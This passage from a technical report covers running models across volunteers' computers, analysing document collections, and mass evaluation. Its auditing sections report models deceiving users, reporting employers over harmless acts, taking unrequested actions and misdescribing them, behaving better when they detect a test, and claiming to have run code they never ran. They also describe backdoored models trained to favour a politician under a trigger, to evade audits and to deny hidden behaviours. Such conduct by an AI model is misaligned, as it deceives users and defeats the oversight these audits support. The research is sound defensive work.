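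A pool can avoid these exchanges by splitting a mixture-of-experts model between layers, like any other model, so that each layer's experts are all on one machine. Chen and colleagues split Mixtral 8×7B this way across four graphics cards. With 32 requests, output fell from 93 tokens per second at a bandwidth of 45 Gbit/s to 33 at an emulated 20 Mbit/s.

### Petals, Parallax and BloomBee

Petals was an early system for running very large models on volunteers' machines over the internet. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) used it to run BLOOM, an open model from that year with 176 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, BLOOM would have needed 44 graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each. Compressing it to eight bits halved both the number of cards, to 22, and the number of hops between them. Each user's program measures the delay to the available servers and picks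 the fastest chain that covers all the model's layers.

The developers tested Petals on 14 servers that belonged to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. It generated 0.83 tokens per second for one user. A single machine that kept the weights in main memory and loaded them layer by layer could generate at most 0.18 tokens per second.

Tests of BLOOM on simulated networks also fit the sum over stages well. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 ms to 100 ms slowed a chain of three servers from 1.66 to 1.23 tokens per second and a chain of twelve from 1.24 to 0.57. This added 0.2 seconds per token for three servers and 0.95 for twelve, or 70 to 80 ms per server. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made almost no difference to a single request.

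Volunteers' machines can also drop out mid-answer, losing their part of the KV cache. In the 2023 version of Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage so that a replacement machine can rebuild the lost cache. The developers tested this with a smaller BLOOM model, split over four graphics cards in a single computer. They generated 1,024 tokens while simulating a failure in 1% of transfers. A program that started over after every failure didn't finish within an hour. Petals generated 2.2 tokens per second, compared with 10.7 without failures.

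Petals assigns layers to machines by a simple rule, and Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARALLAX*, argue that this leaves much of an uneven pool unused. Their system, Parallax, plans in two phases. It first decides how many copies of the model to set up and which machines should hold which layers, using the score

kᵅ / (T + s × r),

where k is the number of copies, T is the computing time, s is the average number of stages per copy, r is the delay per hop, and α sets how much extra copies count. The score rewards extra copies and penalises long chains. Parallax also keeps each copy within one region and gives faster cards more layers. In the second phase, it picks the quickest chain for each new request, which may combine layers from different copies. It bases this choice on delays that the machines report every second or two.

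Tong and colleagues used Parallax to run Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 cards. It completed up to 3.6 times as many requests per second as HexGen, an earlier system, and 1.58 times as many on average. The machines were in data centres about 10 ms apart, although the abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes". If the delay were 50 ms, each hop would add another 40 ms to every token.

BloomBee, which Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, is an extension of Petals. They first measured how much the internet slows Petals by running LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on three machines with an RTX 5090 each and sending 32 requests at a time. Transfer took 17.8% of the inference time in a data centre, and 56.6% with the machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The two links between the states ran at 331 and 76.5 Mbit/s, and each batch was 416 KB.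 At those speeds, a batch would take about 10 ms on the first link and 44 ms on the second, and the total of 54 ms is close to the 58 ms they measured. Most of the transfer time therefore seems to have come from slow links, with distance adding little.

BloomBee reduces this wait in several ways. It moves part of the KV cache into main memory, so each card can hold more layers and the chain needs fewer machines. It splits each batch into smaller ones, so a card can work on one while another is being sent. It also compresses the hidden states without losing information, which cut the data per hop by a quarter in the LLaMA-30B test.

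BloomBee's headline gain, 1.76 times the throughput of Petals, came on an emulated 20 Mbit/s link, where it produced 67 tokens per second. On real internet links between California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens per second and Petals 89, a gain of 21%. Those 108 tokens were spread over 32 requests, so each request got 3.4 per second. At that speed, a 20,000-token answer would take about 1.6 hours. Chen and colleagues say they aim at offline jobs, such as processing large sets of documents, because of the long delays. Wu and colleagues chose offline work for the same reason.

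### Guessing ahead over slow links

A pool could save time by producing several tokens on each trip through the machines. In speculative decoding, a small draft model, which can run on the user's own computer, guesses the next few tokens. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeps those before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual speed-up as two to three times. Under the standard checking rule, the output probabilities are the same as they would be without the guesses.

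Over the internet, the saving comes mostly from fewer trips. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, calculate the time for k accepted tokens by counting the computing k times but the travel only once. In the example with eight machines, four tokens would take

4 × 80 + 400 = 720 ms

instead of 1,920, or 180 ms each. The 20,000-token answer would be ready in an hour. That is a large improvement, but each token still takes seven times Meta's target.

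Song and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 2.59 times on maths problems, using models with 8 billion parameters on data-centre cards joined by 100 Gbit/s links, not over the internet. Eagle3, an existing method they tested for comparison, reached about 2.3 times. Song's method accepts some guesses that the strict rule would reject, if the tokens seem unimportant, so it no longer guarantees unchanged output.

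Speculative decoding can also slow a pool down, because each hop has to carry a hidden state for every guess, including the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth above which guessing pays. Without the small terms for the draft model and the extra checking, it is

S > B × (g − a) × d / ((a − 1) × (λ + c)),

where g is the number of guesses per request and a is the average number of tokens gained per trip. With 16 guesses, four tokens gained and the earlier values for the rest, one request needs only about 9 Mbit/s. A batch of 32 needs 280 Mbit/s, more than many homes can upload. Guessing therefore helps a single request most, while a pool gets most of its output from large batches.

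BloomBee reduces the bandwidth needed by pruning the guesses early. After the first machine has run its layers, a small classifier estimates which guesses are likely to survive the full check, and BloomBee sends only those to the next machine. Chen and colleagues report that this removed 60% of the guesses while keeping 96% of the acceptance rate. In the example, it would cut the required bandwidth from 280 to about 63 Mbit/s.

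The measured benefit was smaller. With pruning, guessing raised BloomBee's output from 104 to 117 tokens per second on a 45 Gbit/s network and from 102 to 103 at 500 Mbit/s, but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 Mbit/s. Without pruning, the results were worse at all three speeds. These tests limited the bandwidth of machines in one cluster. Guessing should help more over longer distances, because each trip saved would have taken longer. However, the best set-up on the real links between California, New Jersey and Canada did not use guessing. BloomBee turns guessing off when the bandwidth is too low for it to help.

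### When splitting is worth it

A pool shouldn't split a model that fits on one card. Qwen3-32B and LLaMA-30B both fit on an RTX 5090 at four bits, so each volunteer in the kind of pool Parallax and BloomBee are meant for could run a whole copy. One RTX 5090 could produce at most about 1,560 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model and 26 short requests. BloomBee's three cards together produced 108 tokens per second. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure is a ceiling for a compressed modern model and the second is a measurement of an older model at 16 bits, but the gap is more than tenfold.

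Splitting a language model also removes most of the advantage that makes it suitable for a dispersed pool, which is that it needs little network traffic for the amount of computation it does. A 10,000-token document is about 40 KB as text, but its hidden states in Llama 3 70B take up 164 MB at every boundary between machines. A pipeline of eight machines therefore does roughly a million operations per byte sent, about the same as the crack simulation that Gray thought should stay inside one cluster. Home connections without data caps make this traffic affordable, but at 100 Mbit/s, sending one document's hidden states across each boundary still takes 13 seconds.

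For the largest models, one well-equipped machine may be a better choice. Petals was several times faster than loading BLOOM's weights from main memory, but BLOOM uses all its parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models use far fewer. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports running one such model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, at four bits on a machine with two ordinary server processors and gaming cards. The machine generated 28 tokens per second, enough to finish the 20,000-token answer in 12 minutes. A university department could own such a machine, and a campaign group might persuade the department to lend it.

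That leaves groups whose members have only gaming PCs, need a model too large for any one of those PCs, and can't rent or borrow a server. Splitting is useful to them if they have many separate questions and can wait. At 39 tokens per second, the eight machines in the example could write about 700 answers of 2,000 tokens in a ten-hour night, perhaps on contracts that a smaller model had misread. More volunteers won't speed up a single long question, and each extra stage adds 50 ms to every token.

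## Reading large document collections

A model small enough to run on one machine can do most document work. Glenn (2026), in *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, ran a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 E4B on one gaming card with 16 GB of memory and used it to answer questions about tables of text, pictures and sound recordings. On 57% of the questions, it matched or beat the average of four other systems running Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five runs of the test cost $0.58, compared with an average of $226.64 for the other systems. Glenn's software explains some of these results, because it avoids giving the model the same text twice and stops once it has enough answers. The small model was slightly ahead on text but behind on pictures and sound. When Glenn had it pick out recordings of damaged cars, it rejected every one.

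Even when the model fits on one machine, some document jobs suit a pool much better than others, because document analysis consists of several operations with different structures. Database researchers study these as semantic operators, which are steps that a user describes in ordinary language and a language model carries out. The term comes from the LOTUS project, and *Semantic Operators* (2024) defines a set of them. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) added operators for long and messy documents, such as police files that run to hundreds of pages.

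In this table, n is the number of documents and b is the number that the model merges in one call.

| Operation | Example | Model calls | Rounds that must follow one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, extracting, filtering | List the payments on this page | n | 1 |
| Matching | Do these two reports describe the same incident? | n(n − 1)/2 | 1 |
| Merging in a tree | Summarise all the reports | about n/(b − 1) | about log n / log b |
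| Following a lead | Who owns the company in this email, and who paid it? | depends on the lead | one per step |

### One document at a time

A filter keeps the documents that meet a condition, such as mentioning a payment to an official. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) defines it as

σ(T) = {t ∈ T : M(t, e) = True},

where T is the collection, t is one document, e is the condition in words, and M(t, e) is one call to the model. No call uses the result of another, so the calls can run in any order on any number of machines. Labelling documents and extracting facts from them have the same structure, except that the model returns a label or a list instead of yes or no.

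Suppose that a collection has 10 million pages of 600 tokens each, or 6 billion tokens, and that each of 1,000 machines reads 2,000 tokens per second. Reading everything once takes

6 × 10⁹ / (1,000 × 2,000) = 3,000 seconds,

or 50 minutes. If only a tenth of the machines are available, it takes about eight hours. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. With a 27-billion-parameter model, 2,000 tokens per second means about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a ninth of an H100's peak, which is plausible for a recent gaming card but not for an old one.

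Longer answers also add time, because a machine writes more slowly than it reads. At an assumed writing speed of 1,000 tokens per second, a 50-token answer for every page adds eight minutes to the full pool's time, and a 300-token summary of every page doubles the original time.

Commercial models can be expensive at this scale. In *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing*, Wei, Shankar and colleagues (2025) tested MOAR, a program that rewrites a DocETL job in many ways and keeps the versions with the best accuracy for their cost. They projected that the most accurate versions would cost $2,670 to $222,000 per million documents, depending on the task.

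For legal contracts, where the model had to find 41 types of clause, the figure was $88,900. MOAR's F1 score on this task was 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the original DocETL. F1 combines precision, the share of extracted items that are right, with recall, the share of the right items that the model found. An extract counted as correct if it overlapped the right passage by little more than 15%, which is a lenient standard. Giving up about 2% of the accuracy cut the cost by 91%. In one version, the model read only the passages that an ordinary text search picked out as likely, which halved the cost and made the results slightly more accurate.

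Test scores can also be too low when the answer key is incomplete. MOAR scored only 38% on a task of matching biomedical papers to drug reactions. Wei and colleagues had GPT-5 reread a sample of the papers, and it classed only 8 of 192 apparent false alarms as real errors. The others were reactions that the papers described but the answer key lacked. The team checked 50 of GPT-5's judgements by hand and agreed with all of them. With a corrected key, the score rose to 97.5%.

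### Matching names and events

To find out which of its documents concern the same person or incident, an organiser has to compare them with one another. The obvious method is one model call per pair. Trummer (2025), in *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently*, gives the cost of comparing two collections this way as

r₁ × r₂ × (p + s₁ + s₂ + g),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of documents, s₁ and s₂ are their average lengths in tokens, p is the length of the instructions, and g is the cost of writing yes or no. In his example, comparing 10,000 advertisements with 10,000 search requests of 100 tokens each takes 20 billion tokens, which would have cost $600,000 at GPT-4's old price. At the $0.29 per million tokens that hosts charge for Qwen3.6 27B, it would cost $5,800.

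The pairs don't depend on one another, so machines can still divide the work. An organiser can cut a collection into 45 blocks and give each machine two of them to compare, which makes 1,035 tasks if each block is also compared with itself. With 10 million pages, each machine would download about 1 GB of text. The problem is the amount of work, since doubling the collection quadruples the number of pairs. Ten million pages form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, and the pool of 1,000 machines would need about 950 years to compare them.

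Trummer reduces the number of calls by putting many documents from each collection into one prompt and asking the model to list all the matches. With 20 advertisements and 20 requests per prompt, the example takes about a twentieth of the tokens. His program starts with large batches. If the list of matches exceeds the model's length limit, the call fails and the program retries with smaller batches.

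A larger saving comes from extracting a few facts first. In *Featurized-Decomposition Join*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) looked for records of the same incident among 2,093 police and court records. Their program has a model extract facts such as the date, place and officers' names from each record, then uses quick calculations to discard pairs whose facts don't fit. The model compares only the remaining pairs. Finding at least 90% of the true matches still cost 44.7% as much as comparing every pair, but the best earlier method cost 81.3%. For legal arguments that cite each other, the new method cost 6.8% as much as comparing every pair, and the best earlier method cost 28%. Zeighami and colleagues used the known answers in place of the model's comparisons, so these tests don't show how often a real model would misjudge a pair.

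This method suits a pool well because facts can be extracted from each document separately. Suppose the first pass over the 10 million pages yields 200,000 different names, and comparing two of them takes 50 tokens. Comparing every pair would take the pool almost six days. If a spelling check first rules out 99.9% of the pairs, comparing the rest takes about eight minutes.

Cheap tests can also discard true matches. In *SemBench* (2025), a benchmark for semantic operators, one matching method cost $0.14 and had a quality score of 0.487, while comparing every pair cost $3.29 and scored 0.703. Many systems decide which pairs to discard by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Trummer warns that this can fail badly when the aim is to find contradictions. In his example, prosecutors compare executives' statements with a company's emails,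 and the email that disproves a statement may not resemble it.

### Merging the results

A summary of a whole collection has to combine results from every part of it. In a tree of merges, the model combines summaries in groups, then combines the results the same way until one remains. With 100,000 summaries and 41 per call, the first round has 2,440 calls, the second has 60, the third has two and the fourth has one. If each call takes a minute and there are enough machines to run each round's calls at once, the merging takes four minutes, though most of the machines are idle after the first round.

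DocETL instead merges by folding. The model reads one batch, writes a running summary and some notes, then revises both after reading each later batch. Folding the same 100,000 summaries takes 2,440 successive calls, or more than 40 hours at a minute each, and extra machines don't help. Shankar and colleagues chose folding because it keeps documents in order, which matters for a book or a chain of events. Merging in a tree is safe when the grouping doesn't affect the result, as when a program adds up payments, but a language model's summary usually depends a little on the grouping.

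Many jobs don't need a single summary of the whole collection. For example, to report on police misconduct, the pool can merge each officer's records separately. The longest chain is then for the officer with the most records.

### Following a lead

Some steps in an investigation have to run in order because each depends on what the previous one found. For example, a reporter might read an email about a payment to an unknown company, find the company's director in a register, search the emails for the director's name, discover a flight, and then look for the other passengers. If the model reread all 10 million pages at every step, ten steps would take more than eight hours even with the full pool.

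A pool can prepare for such searches by extracting every name, company, date and sum into an index during its first pass. One computer can search the index in moments, and the model then reads only the pages the search returns. Reading 50 pages takes 15 seconds at the assumed rate, so ten steps take a few minutes on one machine, and other machines can follow other leads. But the index covers only the details the organiser chose to extract. If a lead depends on something else, such as a nickname or a recurring phrase, the pool may have to read the whole collection again.

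### What is lost by cutting up the text

When many machines read different parts of a collection, each lacks context from the other parts. A machine may read on one page of a trial transcript that "he" fired the gun, while the name is on the page before. DocETL therefore adds context to each piece, such as the pieces just before it, summaries of earlier ones, the headings above it, and details from the front page. The machines can first summarise their own pieces at the same time, so the summaries add only one round to the job. Including the two previous pieces in full triples the reading, which would raise the example's 50 minutes to two and a half hours.

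Shankar and colleagues tried this on 227 documents from California police departments. The simplest version of the job gave a date and place in 67% of its summaries of officers' misconduct and described every incident fully in 42%. A version that cut up the documents and added context reached 92% and 80%. But a version that kept the documents whole reached 91% and 76%, so most of the gain came from having the model summarise the misconduct in each document before merging. The test is weak evidence about the value of added context, since the average document was shorter than one piece.

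Machines that work separately may also use different labels for the same thing. In another test, Shankar and colleagues had a model classify 733 declassified files on paranormal events. It treated labels such as "UFO Sighting", "Category: UFO Sighting" and "Event Type: UFO Sighting" as different types. A further step compared the labels and merged equivalent ones, reducing the total to 83 from either 233 or 164 (the paper gives both figures).

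The organiser can avoid much of this by giving every volunteer the same list of permitted labels. Glenn's software prevents the model from writing anything that isn't on the list. In a test with 24 categories of complaint about cars, this raised the quality score by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The list should include "other", or it may hide a type of event that nobody expected. The list doesn't help with people's names, which the organiser can't list in advance and has to match afterwards.

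Rare facts tend to disappear during merging. Shankar and colleagues had the model collect the places where each type of paranormal event occurred. A single merge per type found 298 places, while folding files into a running result 41 at a time found 435, with no loss of precision. But each fold needs the result of the previous one, so this method is poorly suited to a pool of dispersed computers.

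Wei and colleagues' program found an arrangement better suited to a pool, in which the model extracts the places while reading each file and the last step only combines the lists. On their version of the task, this found an average of 37.3 places per type of event, compared with 5.3 for the original DocETL. The measure doesn't penalise invented places. An organiser can use an ordinary program to combine the lists without dropping any entries, and keep a page reference with each entry so that a reporter can check it.

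Models also invent entries. DocETL can have a model review each result and send it back for correction, which adds a short chain of calls for each document. Shankar and colleagues combined this with splitting the text when processing long files of video-game reviews. The share of cited reviews that didn't exist fell from 46.5% to 31.2%. That is still far too high for a newspaper, but a program that looks up each review number would catch all of them with very little computation.

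### Epstein, police and court files

In January 2026, the US Department of Justice released more than three million documents from its investigation of Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who abused underage girls. Internazionale's *Gli Epstein files analizzati con le intelligenze artificiali* (2026) reports that the official website's keyword search was little help. A search for "artificial" returned more than 1,500 documents. The site offered no bulk download, so volunteers assembled their own copies, and Internazionale warns that someone could have added or altered files in them. A pool should therefore check its copies against the official ones, though this may not be possible for the many files the department later withdrew because they exposed victims. Volunteers may still hold those files, so the organiser also has to decide which files to send to other people's machines.

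About 24 journalists at the New York Times used AI tools to work through the Epstein files release. After two weeks they had reviewed about 3% of it, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. The Times later built an "Epstein Files Engine". *Hacks/Hackers Recaps AI and Investigative Journalism Forum at The New York Times* (2026) quotes the team as saying that its verification standard "worked precisely because most leads did not survive it". The recap gives no count of leads or errors.

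When relevant pages are rare, most of the pages a model flags are usually irrelevant. If 1,000 of 10 million pages matter, and a model finds 900 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, reporters receive about 100,900 pages, fewer than 1% of them useful. The pool can reread the flagged pages with a stricter question in about 30 seconds. This removes many false leads, though a model may repeat some of its mistakes.

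Another team used Sourcebase, a commercial tool that answers questions about document collections and links to the originals. Kessler, a former Washington Post fact-checker who works with the company, wrote in *How You Can Use AI to Investigate Epstein* that the tool avoided the risk of invented answers because it relied only on real documents. Later, in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*, he conceded that it doesn't always get things right. He gave no error rate, but argued that the links let reporters check its answers. As an example of success, he cites Marilyn Thompson, a reporter who used the tool on files that were already public and found a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Epstein's victims.

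The test on California police files, from the Police Records Access Project, provides better figures. In that project, journalists and public defenders collect hundreds of thousands of records. GPT-4o-mini judged more than 1,500 of the summaries, and one of the researchers checked 50 to 100 of its judgements on each criterion, agreeing with 92 to 97% of them. By these judgements, even the version the program chose as best failed to name a specific officer in 13% of cases, left out the date or place in 8%, and described some incident too briefly in 20%. None of the criteria tested whether the officer had done what the summary described, or whether the model had missed other officers. In the project's regular work, people check which names belong to the same officer.

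Public defenders in a large California city have a similar use for such tools. They want to know whether courts apply "enhancement factors", such as threatening someone with a firearm, equally to all racial groups. The model must find evidence of each factor in tens of thousands of pages of police reports and transcripts, so the defenders can compare it with what the courts charged. Wei and colleagues report that the defenders' guidelines require at least 95% precision. The defenders also need recall to be high and equal across racial groups, because a model that missed more evidence in one group's files could create a false disparity or hide a real one.

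All these groups still need people to read the originals. In the example, a pool would take 50 minutes to flag 100,900 pages. If checking each flagged page takes two minutes, 24 reporters would then need about 17 working days to check them all.

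## Testing and auditing models in batches

An evaluation measures how often a model does something, such as solving a problem correctly or rejecting an applicant. The tester asks the model many questions and scores each answer. No answer depends on another, so every combination of question, model, wording of the instructions and random seed is a separate job. The seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices, so a new seed can produce a new answer. The tester combines the results only at the end, in a table of scores.

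The 50,000 invented applications for testing a welfare agency's screening tool might consist of 5,000 different applications, each submitted under ten names. If each application is 1,000 tokens long and each answer is 50 tokens, a pool of 1,000 machines with the speeds assumed for documents would finish in about half a minute. One machine would finish overnight, so a pool is hardly necessary for a test like this. A pool is more useful when each run is long or the test requires millions of runs.

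### How many runs are enough

If a model passes a share p of n independent questions, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is roughly how far the measured rate is likely to be from the rate on all questions of the same kind. When the measured rate is near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.7 with 5,000. Testers also need many runs to detect rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

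Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance = (V + N/K)/n.

V is the variation in difficulty between questions, N is the noise in the model's answers to a single question, and K is the number of answers per question. Asking each question more times reduces only the contribution from noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. V is then 1/12 and N is 1/6, so even unlimited repeats would remove only two thirds of the variance.

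| Test | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 questions, ten times each | 5,000 | 1.4 points |
| 500 questions, repeated without end | unlimited | 1.3 points |
| 5,000 questions, once each | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

Related questions act like partial repeats. For a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one from the simple formula. Ten copies of one welfare application with different names are also related, so they don't count as ten independent applications. They are still useful for comparing names, because subtracting the scores for two names on the same application cancels out the application's own merits.

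Many published evaluations ignore these points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models are not statistically significant.

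### Large parallel evaluations

Testing an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, takes far more computing than asking a model a single question. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. Running a single set one task at a time could take weeks. Spreading the tasks over hundreds of virtual machines in Microsoft's cloud cut this to hours. The models ran on their providers' servers, so the project shows that the tasks divide well but gives little evidence about running the models on home computers.

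More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. (The abstract says it reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties.) Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to read the agents' logs, and found agents that had looked up the test's answers online and others that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also learned from the logs that the software for one test had included real test examples in its instructions, so they threw those results out.

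The leaderboard has since grown to 242 evaluations, each of one agent on one set of tasks, at a total cost of about $46,000, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026). The paper also describes Terminal-Bench 2.0, where 101 agents have each tried 89 command-line tasks five times. That is almost 45,000 attempts, but having only 89 different tasks limits the precision of each agent's score. With difficulty spread as in Miller's example, the score would have a standard error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.4 if the agent's 445 attempts were all at different tasks.

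### Automated auditors

A fixed list of questions covers only the situations its writer thought of. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a program that explores more widely. A person writes a short scenario, for example that an AI adviser discovers its employer will soon push clients into risky investments. One model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the files and tools the target model sees. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. Every scenario has its own auditor, so the conversations can all run at once.

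Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios with each of five auditors, producing 7,770 conversations. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Some models tried to report their employer for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of scenarios to 181 and introduced changes meant to make them more realistic, because a model may behave better than usual when it detects a test. The changes roughly halved how often Claude models' outputs described the scenario as a test. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results, and Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then describing them inaccurately.

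It is awkward for a company to rank its own models against its competitors', and the models used as judges can be biased too. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 rated several OpenAI models more leniently than other judges did. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people would see the results as neutral (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026).

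Petri searches broadly, while a related tool, Bloom, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool reliably separates ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. Each model had 100 conversations per behaviour, repeated three times, for a total of 19,200 conversations.

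A pool could run such audits, since the auditor and the target exchange only text and can be on different volunteers' machines. However, Anthropic says that the auditor's ability limits what Petri can find, and it used leading closed models for this role. A group with only small open models would probably miss more.

### Where extra machines help less

Agent tests still have a long span, meaning a long chain of steps that must run in order. Kapoor and colleagues say that one run often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent writes 50,000 tokens at 60 per second, the writing alone takes about 14 minutes, before adding time for reading and using tools. An auditor's conversation is also a chain, because the auditor picks each message after seeing the last reply. Between rounds, a person has to read the transcripts and improve the scenarios. More machines allow larger rounds, but the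 number of rounds in a week depends mostly on how quickly people do this work.

Differences between machines can distort the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice, and that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, could serve differently compressed versions under the same name. A pool can avoid this by giving every volunteer the same file and software, but it must then check that they use them. Rounding also varies slightly between graphics cards, which can change one token and then the rest of the answer.

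An organiser can reduce the effect of differences between machines by sending all ten copies of an application to the same one. The organiser can also have two halves of the pool answer the same questions, since any gap between their results beyond chance must come from the machines. If the agency runs its model at 16 bits and the volunteers run it at four, the auditors should repeat part of the test at 16 bits on a rented server.

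A pool of volunteers' machines can do little to test closed models, because those models run on their owners' machines. The pool could only write the questions and score the answers. The testers also need the owner's permission and have to pay for each run. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing test because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Even with an open model, auditors of a welfare agency would need the instructions the agency gives the model and any rules it applies to the output.

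### Hidden loyalties and planted behaviour

Someone who trains a model can give it a secret loyalty, which makes it covertly favour a particular person or group. This matters to citizens who use open models to check the powerful, since the model might favour the people they are checking. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models from three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. They trained each model to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user had shown extreme views in that politician's favour. The models did so in about 70% of new test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 2.5% of those that didn't.

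They then tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal the loyalty, with 30 answers for each. They found nothing when the auditor knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew the triggering condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10 to 17% of answers. For three further models, whose harmful training examples were diluted with ordinary chats, the rate was 3% for two and zero for the third.

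Trying many names is mass testing. If 3% of answers show a sign, 100 answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Checking 1,000 public figures would therefore take 100,000 answers, which is little work for a pool. People would still have to read the suspicious answers, as Lamerton and Roger did. A negative result wouldn't clear the model, because one of the diluted models revealed nothing even when tested with the right name.

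Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible condition, but think a brute-force search would cost too much. A large pool of dispersed computers might be able to run it. With 1,000 possible beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, the search takes two million conversations. If each conversation lasts ten minutes and each machine runs six at once, 1,000 machines would finish in a little over two days.

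However, the results might be hard to interpret. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri conversations with each diluted model, giving the auditor both the name and the condition. One of the three models showed the behaviour three times, and the other two never did. False alarms were common: the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations before any loyalty training. The search also fails if the real condition isn't on the list, and working out which conditions to include takes patient investigation.

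In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an automated investigator can find hidden behaviours in models. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including loyalty to a country, and to deny it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. It did this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was correct, which is a generous standard.

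With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts and returned all the answers, raised this to 58%. Giving the investigator summaries of Petri conversations lowered the success rate to 30.9%, though the summaries helped with some behaviours that took several messages to emerge. The gain from varied prompts is encouraging for a pool, but it came mostly from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it, which more prompts wouldn't fix.

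Owners of a model's weights can also test for a suspected behaviour by briefly training the model on examples of it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, update only 3 to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model. A model that already has the behaviour picks it up more readily than one that doesn't, so the auditor needn't know what triggers it. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. Updating 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training for this behaviour, and none of the effect for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have.

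Each combination of model, behaviour and share of parameters is a separate training run, so several machines can divide the work if they have enough memory for training. But the auditor still has to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues didn't test the method on a secret loyalty or compare it with others in a realistic audit.

Auditors who can get the training data can look for planted examples directly, and a pool can divide the documents among its computers. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each diluted training set were. In the least diluted set, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted, compared with three of five in the next set and one of three in the most diluted. These are small numbers, and an attacker could write examples that look harmless. Most developers of open-weight models also keep their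 training data private.

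## Many agent runs, from separate tasks to one shared project

A pool can run thousands of agents at once, but how much this helps depends on how their tasks are related. The agents might all have different tasks, all attempt the same task, or each do part of one shared project.

Separate tasks are the simplest case because they divide among machines as easily as the questions in a model test. The main limit is memory. An RTX 5090 running a 27-billion-parameter model can cache roughly 52,000 tokens, and an agent that has read several long files can fill half of that. The card could then hold only two such agents, so checking the accounts of 500 companies at once, with one agent per company, would take 250 cards.

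### Repeated attempts at one task

An agent that fails a task may succeed on another try, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

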